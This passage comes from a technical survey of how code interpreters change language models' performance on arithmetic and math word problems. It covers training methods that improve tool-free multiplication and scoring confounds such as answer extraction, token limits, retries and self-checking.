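Starting afresh at each step also keeps old errors out of the model's input, as *LEAD* (2026) explains for a similar method. Because the division into steps and the voting help keep a long run correct, the result doesn't show that a model could write a million correct moves in one answer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro and still describes a sharp collapse once the solution gets too long for a model to keep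 track of.

### The same long task with and without code

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) compared recent models with and without code on a task that can't be a familiar puzzle, because its hidden rule consists of many randomly chosen terms. Each term is on when its own switch and three of 12 data bits are all 1, and the rule's output is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. The model is given the first g terms and 32 rows of bits with their outputs. It has to find the three data bits in the next term from 220 possible combinations.

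To do this, the model must first work out what the known terms contribute to each row. With 127 known terms, about half of them switched on, this takes roughly 2,000 small checks.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
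| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Both models could reason at length before answering, so this isn't a comparison with direct answers. Sol scored 88% with code on the longest task, even counting as wrong the four of its 50 runs that failed because of server errors.

A model could understand the task and still get these results without tools. At 99.9% accuracy per check, it would get all 2,000 right only about 14% of the time. The model might reach the right answer despite some wrong checks, or it might give up on the full calculation and guess, so we can't infer its accuracy per check from the scores.

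Koplow and colleagues also tested whether having a program helps when the model can't run it. They let two smaller Qwen3 models solve one step with code, left the working program and its output in the conversation, and then switched off code execution for the next step. Even with three chances to revise their answers, the models were right at most 0.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

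## Training that improves arithmetic without tools

Further training can help show why a model fails to multiply two large numbers without Python. If even one network of the same design learns to get the answers right, the architecture doesn't prevent multiplication of numbers of that length. The original model did worse without Python because of what it had learned, not because of a limit on what such a network can compute.

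The comparison works only if the task stays the same. If a model learns to write out long multiplication, that doesn't show it can answer directly, and a network that reads digits in a new way isn't quite the same network as before.

### Teaching a model to write the steps

Liu and Low (*Goat*, 2023) trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about a million arithmetic questions. Without writing out intermediate steps, it learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 16 digits, and to multiply or divide a long number by a single digit. But when they trained it to multiply two four-digit numbers the same way, its accuracy stayed at zero.

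They therefore broke long multiplication into pieces that the model could already do. For 397 × 4429, Goat writes out these steps:

4429 × (300 + 90 + 7)
= 4429 × 300 + 4429 × 90 + 4429 × 7
= 1328700 + 398610 + 31003
= 1727310 + 31003
= 1758313

Each product involves one digit and some zeros, and each addition has only two terms. Division works similarly, by repeatedly subtracting multiples of the divisor. These are the scores, in percent, beside those of GPT-4 in May 2023:

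| Task | GPT-4 | Goat | Does Goat write steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two 16-digit numbers | 94.1 | 97.6 | No |
| Add a 16-digit and an 8-digit number | 9.4 | 97.1 | No |
| Multiply two 4-digit numbers | 5.3 | 96.9 | Yes |
| Multiply two 6-digit numbers | 0.0 | 96.8 | Yes |
| Divide a 12-digit by a 6-digit number | 0.0 | 89.3 | Yes |

GPT-4 answered directly, so the comparison in the lower rows is unequal. Asking it to work step by step helped only slightly, though, because it misaligned digits, miscopied numbers and got some single-digit products wrong.

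The addition scores probably have more to do with how the models tokenize numbers. LLaMA gives each digit its own token, which makes it easier to line up two numbers of different lengths than it is with GPT-4's longer tokens. Liu and Low also trained Bloom, OPT, Pythia and other models on the same questions, and all of them struggled even with addition.

Written steps help only if each one is small enough. When Liu and Low left out the term-by-term addition, accuracy on four-digit multiplication fell sharply, but leaving out the step that splits the number made little difference. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that had the same problem and scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, it got all six partial products right, but its training format required it to add them in a single step,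 and it wrote 43992 instead of 42269.

### Taking the steps away again

Liu and Low called direct multiplication of long numbers "unlearnable", meaning that ordinary training didn't achieve it. A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024, *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*) taught it to a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers.

The researchers first trained the model to write out its steps. For 12 × 34, the training text contained the question, the partial products 48 + 360, and the answer 408, with the digits of every number reversed so that the units came first. They then deleted the first few tokens of the steps and continued training, removing about eight more tokens with each pass through the data until only questions and answers remained. At each stage, the model had to do slightly more of the calculation internally but could still use any remaining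 steps.

| Training for GPT-2 Small | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only, direct answer | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps gradually removed, direct answer | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Steps kept, written out before the answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The top two rows are close to an ideal version of the test because only the training differs, while the network and task stay the same. Long multiplication belongs to TC0, so theory had never ruled out a good result. The trained network multiplies nine-digit numbers without the 246 tokens of written working.

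The method is sensitive to training details. Deleting 16 tokens at a time instead of 8 made training fail on seven-digit numbers, and deleting from the end of the steps worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. In one test with faster deletion, only one of two runs on nine-digit numbers learned the task, though they differed only in their random starting point.

With 11-digit numbers, the model never learned to answer with all the steps removed, although it kept more than 70% accuracy with enough of them removed to answer four times as fast. This could be the limit of a 12-layer network of that size. But longer steps take longer to train on, and Deng and colleagues stopped every run after 24 hours or 200 passes through the data, so training may have ended too soon.

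### What ordinary training misses

Bai and colleagues examined the internals of their two-layer network, which had learned four-digit multiplication by the same method, to find what the failed network lacked.

Consider 47 × 86 = 4042. In the units column, 7 × 6 = 42, so one writes 2 and carries 4. The tens column has two products, 4 × 6 and 7 × 8, which add up to 80. With the carry that makes 84, so one writes 4 and carries 8. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counting from the units as 0, the running total for column k is

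Tₖ = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of the column total Tₖ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits carry to the next column. The written digit doesn't determine the carry, because a 4 in the tens column could come from a total of 84 or 74. The network has to work out the carry from the original digits, and the middle of the answer depends on many of them. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digit pairs.

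The successful network deals with this by storing products and fetching them later. In the first layer, attention picks out two digits at a time, and the network stores information about their product in the vector at that position. Before the network writes an answer digit, attention in the second layer goes to the positions that hold the products for that column and the carry. Some of these positions belong to answer digits it has already written, so even in a direct answer, the positions of early digits can store intermediate results for later ones.

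A probe could read the running total much more accurately from this network's vectors than from those of the failed network, which was trained only on questions and answers. The failed network also lacked some necessary connections, since changing an early digit in the question often had too little effect on its scores for the middle digits of the answer.

The failed network learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit almost immediately, then the third from the right, but never learned the four in between. It got about 81% of digits right but only 1% of whole answers. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers learning to multiply a 40-digit number by a single digit also learned the digits from both ends inward, and Satariyan and colleagues saw the same order in their six-layer network. The units digit needs only one product, and the leading digit depends mostly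 on the rough size of the answer, so a network can predict both without doing the full calculation.

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training settles in a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer improve the predictions even though a much better set of weights exists. One reason may be that doing only part of the computation barely improves the predictions. A network that has three of a column's four products can predict the last digit of their sum little better than chance.

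Their repair fits that explanation. They attached a simple readout to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to estimate the running total at each digit. If zₖ is the estimate, the network minimizes

ordinary prediction error + λ × average of (zₖ − Tₖ)²

where λ sets the weight of the extra term. An estimate of 80 for a true total of 84 now counts as nearly right, so training can improve the total gradually. The two-layer network reached 99% this way without ever seeing written steps.

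Giving a network information about intermediate values is therefore one way to improve its multiplication, but it may not be the only one. Satariyan and colleagues got up to 89% accuracy from questions and answers alone by putting spaces between the digits. They also used a million examples, against Bai and colleagues' 80,800, and chose them so that problems with many carries were common. Most of their network's mistakes were digits off by exactly one, which is what a slightly wrong carry would produce. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained without written steps, which scored 95% on four-digit multiplication and 90% on five-digit. The 1% that Bai and colleagues report therefore applies to one way of training, rather than to direct multiplication in general.

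### Marking each digit's place

A network can also fail at arithmetic because it doesn't track which digits share a place value. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) thought this was the main obstacle in addition. Transformers usually encode a token's position in the whole text, so the tens digits of two numbers have unrelated positions.

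Abacus embeddings add a vector to each digit that marks its place within its own number. The numbers are written units first, so all the units digits get the same label, all the tens digits get the next one, and so on. During training, the labels start from a random point between 1 and 100 instead of always from 1, so training on short numbers also covers the labels needed for longer ones.

The networks had 12 to 122 million parameters and trained for one day on a single graphics card, on sums of up to 20 digits. On longer sums, up to 100 digits, a standard 16-layer transformer with the new labels scored 92.9%. Feeding the question back in at every layer and running the same eight layers twice raised this to 99.1%. Some networks still got at least 95% right at 120 digits, six times the length they had trained on, compared with two and a half times for the best earlier method.

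All of these are direct answers, but writing the units first makes them easier than they look. In a sum of two numbers, the network can work out the carry from the two digits in a column and the answer digit below them, so it needs to look back only one column. By contrast, Baeumel and colleagues' models had to write the hundreds digit first. McLeish and colleagues showed that depth wasn't the obstacle, but they changed both the order of the digits and the way the network marks them, so they haven't shown that an unmodified language model could learn the same skill.

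### Rewards for correct products

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's multiplication without showing it a method. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) rewarded two Qwen models only when the final product was exactly right. The models could write up to 4,096 or 8,192 tokens before answering, so the results apply to multiplication with written working.

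Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% within 100 training steps when it practiced on three-digit or four-digit numbers. When it practiced only on five-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. If a model never gets an answer right, there is no success for training to reinforce. For a simplified task with L steps, Huang and colleagues show that the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

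Δᴸ × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is roughly how much likelier the model is to take the right next step than a wrong one. With Δ = 0.5, the signal is 1/64 for a task of 5 steps and practically zero for one of 45.

Training on easier questions can get the model past this barrier. When the practice questions covered every length from three to nine digits, the model could learn each length soon after the one below it. When they covered only three, six and nine digits, it never learned the nine-digit problems. The five-digit failure is therefore weak evidence of a limit in the network itself, since a better mix of questions was enough to fix it.

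*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows more directly what the rewards change. It trained models on five-digit multiplication, with the steps written out in a quarter of the examples. The models learned to give both long answers, which were mostly right, and short ones, which were close to random guesses. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised accuracy, and the average answer got longer. It seems to have taught the models to write out the steps more often, which does not improve their direct answers.

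### Beyond the trained lengths

Python can multiply numbers of any length that fits in memory, but nearly all of these trained models stop working well on numbers slightly longer than those they were trained on. Goat's addition gets steadily worse after 16 digits. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on numbers of four to six digits and could handle up to nine digits before its accuracy dropped sharply.

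Abacus embeddings are the main exception, and their success is mostly confined to addition and subtraction. With eight times the computing power, McLeish and colleagues got nearly perfect multiplication of numbers up to 15 digits, but only within the lengths used in training. Networks trained to sort lists of up to 10 numbers, with up to 10 digits each, sorted fewer than 5% of lists correctly when both limits were raised to 30. According to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), ordinary transformers still struggle even to add binary numbers longer than those in training unless the text marks which digits correspond.

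Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the numbers in a line and giving them to a transformer, whereas Bai and colleagues attribute it to long-range dependencies. Wei put the products of single binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbors. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network correctly multiplied every pair tested at 4,096 bits (over 1,200 decimal digits). Small transformers also learned the single update perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

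The grid already contains every product in a suitable place, so the network does only part of the multiplication. For the longest numbers, the network applied its rule 4,106 times, far more than the number of layers in a language model. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports similar success with small trained controllers that carry out a procedure one step at a time. After training on numbers of at most five digits, some of them could add 5,000-digit numbers and multiply 1,000-digit ones, over runs of tens of millions of steps, although not every training schedule worked. Both systems learned a simple rule and repeated it as often as necessary, which is much closer to running a Python loop than to a language model answering directly.

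### Other skills and word problems

Many of these networks only do arithmetic. McLeish and colleagues didn't test theirs on language. A general model may not have enough spare weights for nine-digit multiplication, and training it for arithmetic can also damage its existing skills. *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling* (2022) found that DistilBERT, a small language model, became much worse at judging grammar after arithmetic training, though it could still recognize paraphrases fairly well.

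The damage can be modest in a larger model. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on math questions with worked solutions, using a low learning rate. The model's average score on general tests fell from 66.89 to 64.15. With some layers kept fixed during training, the score fell only to 66.11, and the model learned about as much math. The training covered more than bare arithmetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of training on arithmetic alone.

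Better arithmetic does carry over to word problems, at least in small models. Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, trained models on 1.3 million calculations before training them on about 175,000 worked solutions to GSM8K questions. The models wrote out their steps in all of these tests, and each pair shows the score without and with the arithmetic training:

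| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-Base | 17.5 → 21.4 | 31.1 → 42.2 | 20.4 → 22.5 |
| FlanT5-Large | 22.4 → 27.7 | 45.0 → 73.3 | 23.2 → 33.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.9 → 24.3 | 52.8 → 75.0 | 22.3 → 30.2 |

In one GSM8K question, Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages. Without the arithmetic training, FlanT5-Large wrote 6 + 38 = 42 and got the total wrong. After the training, the model followed the same plan, wrote 44 and reached the correct total of 82.

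To check whether arithmetic explained the gains, Gangwar and colleagues gave the models correct solutions up to the point of a calculation and asked for the result. The arithmetic training improved these results by 11.7% on average. The training helped most on MultiArith, where the reasoning is simple, and much less on GSM8K. The gains also persisted under majority voting over eight answers, which suggests that the models had been getting many calculations consistently wrong rather than making random errors.

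The benefit of arithmetic training depended on how much training on word problems followed. With only about 7,000 worked solutions, arithmetic training still raised FlanT5-Large's score on GSM8K from 12.9% to 17.1%, but it lowered GPT-2 Large's from 8.5% to 7.1%. Gangwar and colleagues think the arithmetic training had made GPT-2 harder to adapt to other tasks.

Deng and colleagues also tried removing the written steps from GSM8K solutions. Mistral 7B scored 38% after ordinary training on direct answers, 51% after training that gradually removed the steps, and 68% when it could write the steps out. For Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the three scores were 28%, 31% and 74%. The steps in these solutions had a median length of 24 tokens, about a tenth of the length for nine-digit multiplication, yet the models were much less successful at learning to work without them. Long multiplication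 follows the same procedure every time, while each word problem needs its own plan, and planning is probably harder to do without writing anything down.

Larger models probably have less to gain, since Yoshida and colleagues found so few numerical slips in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's written solutions.

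## Answer extraction, retries and self-checking as confounds

A tool gap can grow, shrink or change sign even when the network's internal computation stays the same. Each score depends on how the testers extract the final answer from the model's output, how much the model may write, and how many attempts it gets. When these differ between written working and programs, they are confounds, because they can cause a gap unrelated to the calculation Python takes over.

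### Finding the answer in the text

For the bakery question, Python prints 74 and the scoring software compares it with the stored answer. With chain of thought, the software first has to find the 74 in the model's text. Suppose the model writes "93 + 39 = 132" on one line and "That leaves 74 of the 200 loaves" on the next. A rule that takes the last number gets 200, and a rule that looks for a number after an equals sign gets 132, so both would mark a correct solution wrong.

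Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much this step matters by itself. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, and Verma scored the same saved text with three rules:

| Where the software looks for the answer | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
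| Number after a phrase like "answer is" or an equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The bottom rule often extracted numbers from intermediate arithmetic. If the same model had scored 90% with programs, its tool gap would have been about 35 points under the bottom rule and roughly zero under the top one, even though the written solutions were the same.

Weak models can be especially hard to score. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on an easy set of multiple-choice science questions, pattern-matching software failed to find any answer in 98.7% of responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, but in none from the 9-billion-parameter version. Some of the apparent difference in ability between small and large models may therefore be a difference in formatting.

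Training can improve the formatting too. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) compares two versions of a model on MATH, where the scoring software expects the final answer in a box. If b is the share of responses with a boxed answer,

score = b × accuracy of boxed answers + (1 − b) × accuracy of the rest

The share of answers that were boxed rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while the accuracy of boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The formula gives a rise in the overall score from about 51% to 86%. Boxing more answers at the original accuracy would produce about 33 of those 35 points. The paper warns that the questions with boxed answers may differ between the two versions, so regrading every response would be a better test of ability.

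Programs also have formatting problems. Python may print 0.25 where the answer key has 25%, or 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2. The fairest approach is to have both methods end with the same kind of final line and to grade both with one checker that accepts equivalent forms. Verma recommends testing such a checker on examples that people have graded. Testers should also report how many responses the checker couldn't parse under each method, because excluding those could remove mostly hard questions.

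### Scoring choices in the 2022 experiments

Chen and colleagues made several choices that affected the gap between programs and chain of thought, and they didn't all favor programs.

On FinQA, the 0.1% tolerance for chain-of-thought answers allows small calculation errors, which raises the chain-of-thought score and narrows the gap. The tolerance is still tight enough that Codex's price for the discounted bag, which was off by about 0.13%, would have narrowly failed.

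On AQuA, the model received a second prompt to choose the option closest to the program's result, which raises the program score and widens the gap with chain-of-thought. Much of this effect is fair, since a model working in words can choose an option as part of its solution. But choosing the closest option can also turn a wrong result into a correct answer. If the options are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 and the program prints 41 instead of 40, the model will probably still choose 40. Using the same second prompt on chain-of-thought results would give them the same advantage.

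In the tests without worked examples, Chen and colleagues discouraged the model from writing comments by subtracting 2 from the hash symbol's raw score at each step, which cuts the symbol's odds to about a seventh (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). They say this greatly improved performance, so it widened the gap between programs and chain of thought. They took the chain-of-thought scores from earlier work, which had no comparable adjustment and needed an extra step to extract the answer. Programs scored 57.0% on GSM8K and chain of thought scored 40.5%. An unknown part of that 16.5-point difference comes from the adjustment and the extra step. Some may also come from a difference between models, because the chain-of-thought score is GPT-3's and the program score appears to be Codex's.

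### Running out of room

A token limit can produce a gap by cutting off written solutions before they reach an answer. Verma also varied this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, with everything else fixed:

| Token limit | Responses cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Verma turned on the model's long private reasoning with a limit of 256 tokens, which left no room for an answer, and the model scored 8.4%. Such a limit would affect short programs much less, so tight limits tend to widen the tool gap. Liu and Ran's token limits on GSM-AB may have had this effect.

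A higher token limit barely lengthens responses to easy questions. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only 7 of the 1,319 answers and increased the average response from 290 tokens to 293. Testers can raise the limit until almost no response is cut off under either method, then report how many tokens each method used.

The extra tokens can also raise the score with tools. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues made models with an interpreter reason for longer by replacing the end-of-reasoning marker with a word such as "wait". This improved results on mathematics, ordering and optimization, though not consistently on other tasks. If the tool version in a comparison gets more tokens for reasoning, some of the improvement attributed to Python will come from those tokens.

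Even the software that runs the model can change its score. Verma cites a survey in which one reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same weights and prompts. Scores with and without tools should come from the same program.

### A second try after an error

If a program crashes, Python returns an error message, and many systems let the model try again. A mistake in written working produces no such signal. *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) shows how much these retries can add. In its basic method, a model writes its whole solution as a program using SymPy. The program includes assertions, which stop it if a condition fails, for example if a length comes out negative. An extended version, SymCode+, sends any error or failed assertion back to the model, which gets two or three attempts in total.

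| Model | Benchmark | Chain of thought | SymCode, one run | SymCode+, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | OlympiadBench | 34.4 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | AIME | 20.0 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | OlympiadBench | 63.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | AIME | 51.6 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OlympiadBench | 22.4 | 35.2 | 38.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AIME | 11.6 | 18.3 | 21.6 |

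Retries added 3.2 to 6.7 points on AIME and OlympiadBench, and 0.6 to 4.4 on the easier MATH-500. For Llama on OlympiadBench, they turned a 3.2-point advantage for chain of thought into a 2.4-point advantage for programs. These differences come from few problems. The AIME set has 60, so a 3.3-point difference is two problems. OlympiadBench has 674, but every score on it is a multiple of 0.8, which suggests a sample of 125. If so, Llama's 5.6-point gain from retries is seven problems.

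A retry gives the model another chance and information about what went wrong. If a share c of first programs fail and a new attempt succeeds with probability s, the score rises by c × s, even if the model learns nothing from the error message. Llama needed a retry on over 28% of problems, and its average gain across the three benchmarks was 5.6 points, so s was about 20%. Some of those successes might have come from simply writing a new program. To test this, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues could replace the error message with a bare request to try again. For a fair comparison with chain of thought, testers can allow one run per program or give both methods the same number of attempts.

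Methods given the same number of attempts can use different numbers of tokens. Chain of thought used an average of 2,991 tokens per problem, SymCode 699, and SymCode+ 890. Even with its retries, SymCode+ used less than a third as many tokens as chain of thought, so a comparison at equal token use would allow it several more attempts.

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also removed parts of the system one after another for GPT-5-nano on the AIME problems. The score fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without retries, to 58.5% without assertions as well, and to 48.3% when ordinary numerical Python also replaced SymPy. The last score is slightly below the 51.6% for chain of thought, so exact arithmetic alone gave no visible advantage on this small set. The full system's lead over chain of thought came from algebra software, checks and retries, although removing them in a different order might change how much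 each appears to contribute.

Scoring may also have contributed to the gains, which were largest on problems whose answers are expressions rather than single numbers. An answer had to match the stored one exactly. SymPy can put an expression into a standard form, whereas a model working in words may leave a correct answer in a form that doesn't match.

### GPT-4 Code Interpreter in 2023

An early experiment separated a single run of code from everything that can follow it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, tested a version of GPT-4 that could run Python, read the output and continue. They changed only the instructions in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues give these scores on MATH:

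| Instruction | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Use no code | 60.80 | |
| Use code only once | 67.58 | +6.78 |
| No restriction | 69.69 | +2.11 |
| Also check the answer with code | 73.54 | +3.85 |

Running the interpreter once accounts for just over half of the total 12.7-point gain. The rest depends on running it repeatedly, which lets the model split a solution into smaller programs, repair faulty ones and check its answer.

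One problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 6 and least common multiple is 126. Without code, the model correctly found that the product is 756, listed pairs with that product, and chose 21 and 36, whose sum is 57. It made a slip by missing the smaller sum of 27 and 28, which was on its own list, and a reasoning error by not requiring both numbers to be multiples of 6. One run of code fixed the slip, giving 27 and 28, but not the reasoning error. With unrestricted code, the model searched only multiples of 6 and found 18 and 42, which give the right answer, 60. No error message prompted the correction, so working in smaller pieces may have helped, or the model may just have done better on that attempt.

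The choice of baseline mattered even more than the number of runs. Zhou and colleagues describe the unrestricted score as a 27.5-point improvement over GPT-4, which had scored 42.2%. But the code-running version scored 60.8% when told not to use code. About 18.6 points of the improvement therefore came from differences between the models or their prompts, leaving a tool gap of only 8.9 points. (The ban wasn't perfect, since the model still ran code occasionally on very hard problems.)

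Zhou and colleagues found that self-checking helped only when the model checked its answers with code, which raised the score in all seven subjects. When they asked it to check in ordinary language instead, the overall score fell slightly, from 69.69% to 69.29%, with losses in four subjects.

The network may have been able to do these checks without code. In one problem, GPT-4 had to find the smallest positive whole number x for which 100,000,000 ÷ x⁴ is less than 1. It used Python to find that the fourth root of 100,000,000 is 100, and answered 100. When it had to check that answer with code, the check returned False, and it changed its answer to 101. GPT-4 could surely have worked out that 100⁴ is 100,000,000 without Python. The code made it test the exact condition and returned a result it could not reconcile with its first answer.

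Zhou and colleagues then used the checks to weight votes among several answers. An answer that passed its check counted as 1 vote, an uncertain one as 0.5 and a failed one as 0.2. In one example, six attempts answered 5 and four answered 2, but most of the 5s had failed their checks:

votes for 2 = 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5
votes for 5 = 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.3

The weighted vote gave the correct answer, 2. With 16 attempts per problem, this method scored 84.32% on MATH. Comparing that score with a single written solution would mix the effects of Python, self-checking and 15 extra attempts, so a fair comparison needs 16 written attempts as well.

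These results are now mainly of historical interest, but scores for current models that use code usually reflect repeated runs and self-checks. To isolate what Python's calculation adds, testers can run one finished program per problem and take its output as the answer, as Gao and colleagues did with PAL.

### Programs that skip the calculation

A program can return the correct answer without calculating anything. *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* (Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow, 2025) sorted programs by how they reached their answers, and some just returned a number. In an example from the paper's labeling guide, the program sets x to 6, with a comment that this is the least common multiple of 3 and 2, and returns x. Python computes nothing here, so the result is a direct answer written as a program.

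Other programs leave out part of the calculation. In one example, one number is twice another, their sum is 12, and the task is to find their greatest common divisor. The network solves the equations itself and writes a program that starts with 4 and 8, so Python computes only the divisor.

The researchers also counted programs that try every possible value without using mathematics to narrow the search, and programs with no coherent plan. Together with programs that return a bare answer, these made up 43% of programs from Llama 3.1 8B on selected problems from ASDiv, 29% from StarCoder2, 26% from GPT-4, 14% from GPT-4o-mini and 7% from Qwen2.5 7B. Most of GPT-4's programs in this group were searches, while StarCoder2 more often returned a bare answer. On the harder MATH-500, searches and bare answers were about twice as common for the three models tested.

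On MATH-500, 46.1% of StarCoder2's bare answers were correct, compared with 10.0% of its programs that called a mathematical library. Al-Khalili and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorized answers, which is plausible for a public benchmark. But the model may also have skipped the steps mainly on questions easy enough to answer directly. GPT-4o-mini often wrote its reasoning in comments before returning a number. This is chain of thought inside a program, which Chen and colleagues tried to suppress.

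Such programs don't change the gap if the network would give the same correct answer without tools, but they make Python look useful where it did nothing. If the network miscalculates a hidden step, the program fails and the gap understates what Python could have added. In a sample of 20 programs by Llama and StarCoder2 that used only basic operations, 8 contained a step that the model had worked out itself and got wrong, and the error spread through the rest of the code. Programs that search for an answer do use Python, but they show the benefit of fast trial and error more than of accurate arithmetic.

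The shares are approximate because a classifier sorted most of the programs. It was trained only on examples from ASDiv, where it agreed with human labels 81% of the time, so the MATH-500 shares are less certain. A more direct test is to change the numbers in a question and give the program the new ones as input. A program that calculates its answer should still work, while one that just returns 6 will keep returning 6.

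### Better answers with weaker reasoning

Access to Python can also make a model's reasoning worse. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems. They had used a language model to select problems for which Python is helpful but not enough. Besides the final answers, they measured three aspects of the reasoning, using only solutions with correct answers:

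- the miss rate, which is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks
- the win rate, which is how often GPT-5, as a judge, preferred one version's reasoning to the other's
- the step score, from a model trained to recognize faulty steps

| Model | Interpreter | Correct answers | Miss rate | Win rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | No | 37.6 | 45.9 | 52.4 | 76.7 |
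| Average of seven | Yes | 43.3 | 48.8 | 47.6 | 71.1 |
| o4-mini | No | 45.1 | 45.5 | 49.0 | 73.6 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 64.4 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | No | 67.5 | 38.8 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 71.9 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 28.0 | 50.9 | 41.3 | 77.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 40.5 | 52.8 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

On average, the interpreter improved the answers but worsened all three measures of reasoning. A typical fault was testing many cases in Python and treating the pattern as proved. Lin and Xu's model did something similar with its cubic equations.

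Contrary to the averages, the judge preferred the solutions with the interpreter for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose answers improved most. The other measures have weaknesses too. A valid solution can skip steps in the reference by taking a different route, and the step score was higher for GPT-4.1-mini than for GPT-5, which suggests that the score is unreliable for long solutions. Models with an interpreter may also have solved harder problems, on which complete reasoning is more difficult. Comparing only problems that a model solved both with and without the interpreter would remove that difference.

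Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did make that restriction when they compared types of error. Logic errors became more common with the interpreter in all seven models, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, while errors in algebra and arithmetic became less common in four. They also inspected the 70 solutions that their measures flagged as most suspicious, and found that 54.3% relied on Python in place of necessary reasoning. Because of that selection, the percentage doesn't apply to solutions in general.

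This effect can hide some of the benefit of exact calculation. If Python prevents slips but also leads the model to skip reasoning it could have done, the tool gap measures only the net effect. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell slightly with the interpreter, from 30.0% to 28.7%. For GPT-4.1, adding one sentence that told the model to treat Python's results only as hints raised its win rate from 45.6% to 52.7% but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Its tool gap shrank from 2.4 points to 0.5, although neither the network nor Python had changed. Further training on examples of better tool use avoided this trade-off, with a win rate of 58.2% and an accuracy of 27.6%.

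### Withholding or shuffling Python's output

When a model reads Python's output before it continues, testers can leave the prompt and attempts alone and change only what comes back. They can return the real output, withhold it, or substitute the output of a program for a different question. The difference

A(real output) − A(output withheld)

shows how much the returned information helps. If it is close to zero, writing the code may have helped the model organize its solution, but running the code added little.

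Shuffling the outputs instead tests whether the model relies on them. A large drop in accuracy shows that it does, and it may even abandon a correct result of its own for a wrong one. The substituted numbers need to be plausible, because the model may ignore an output such as −4,000,000 loaves and recalculate. Error messages can be shuffled among failed programs in the same way, so that the model still gets a second attempt but without the useful information.

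Withholding the interpreter's output is fair only if the model has room to work out the result in words, which Wang and colleagues' model did not have. A model trained with an interpreter may also do worse when no output arrives. Testers should therefore also give the same model an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and treat the better of the two scores as the closer estimate of what it can do without Python.
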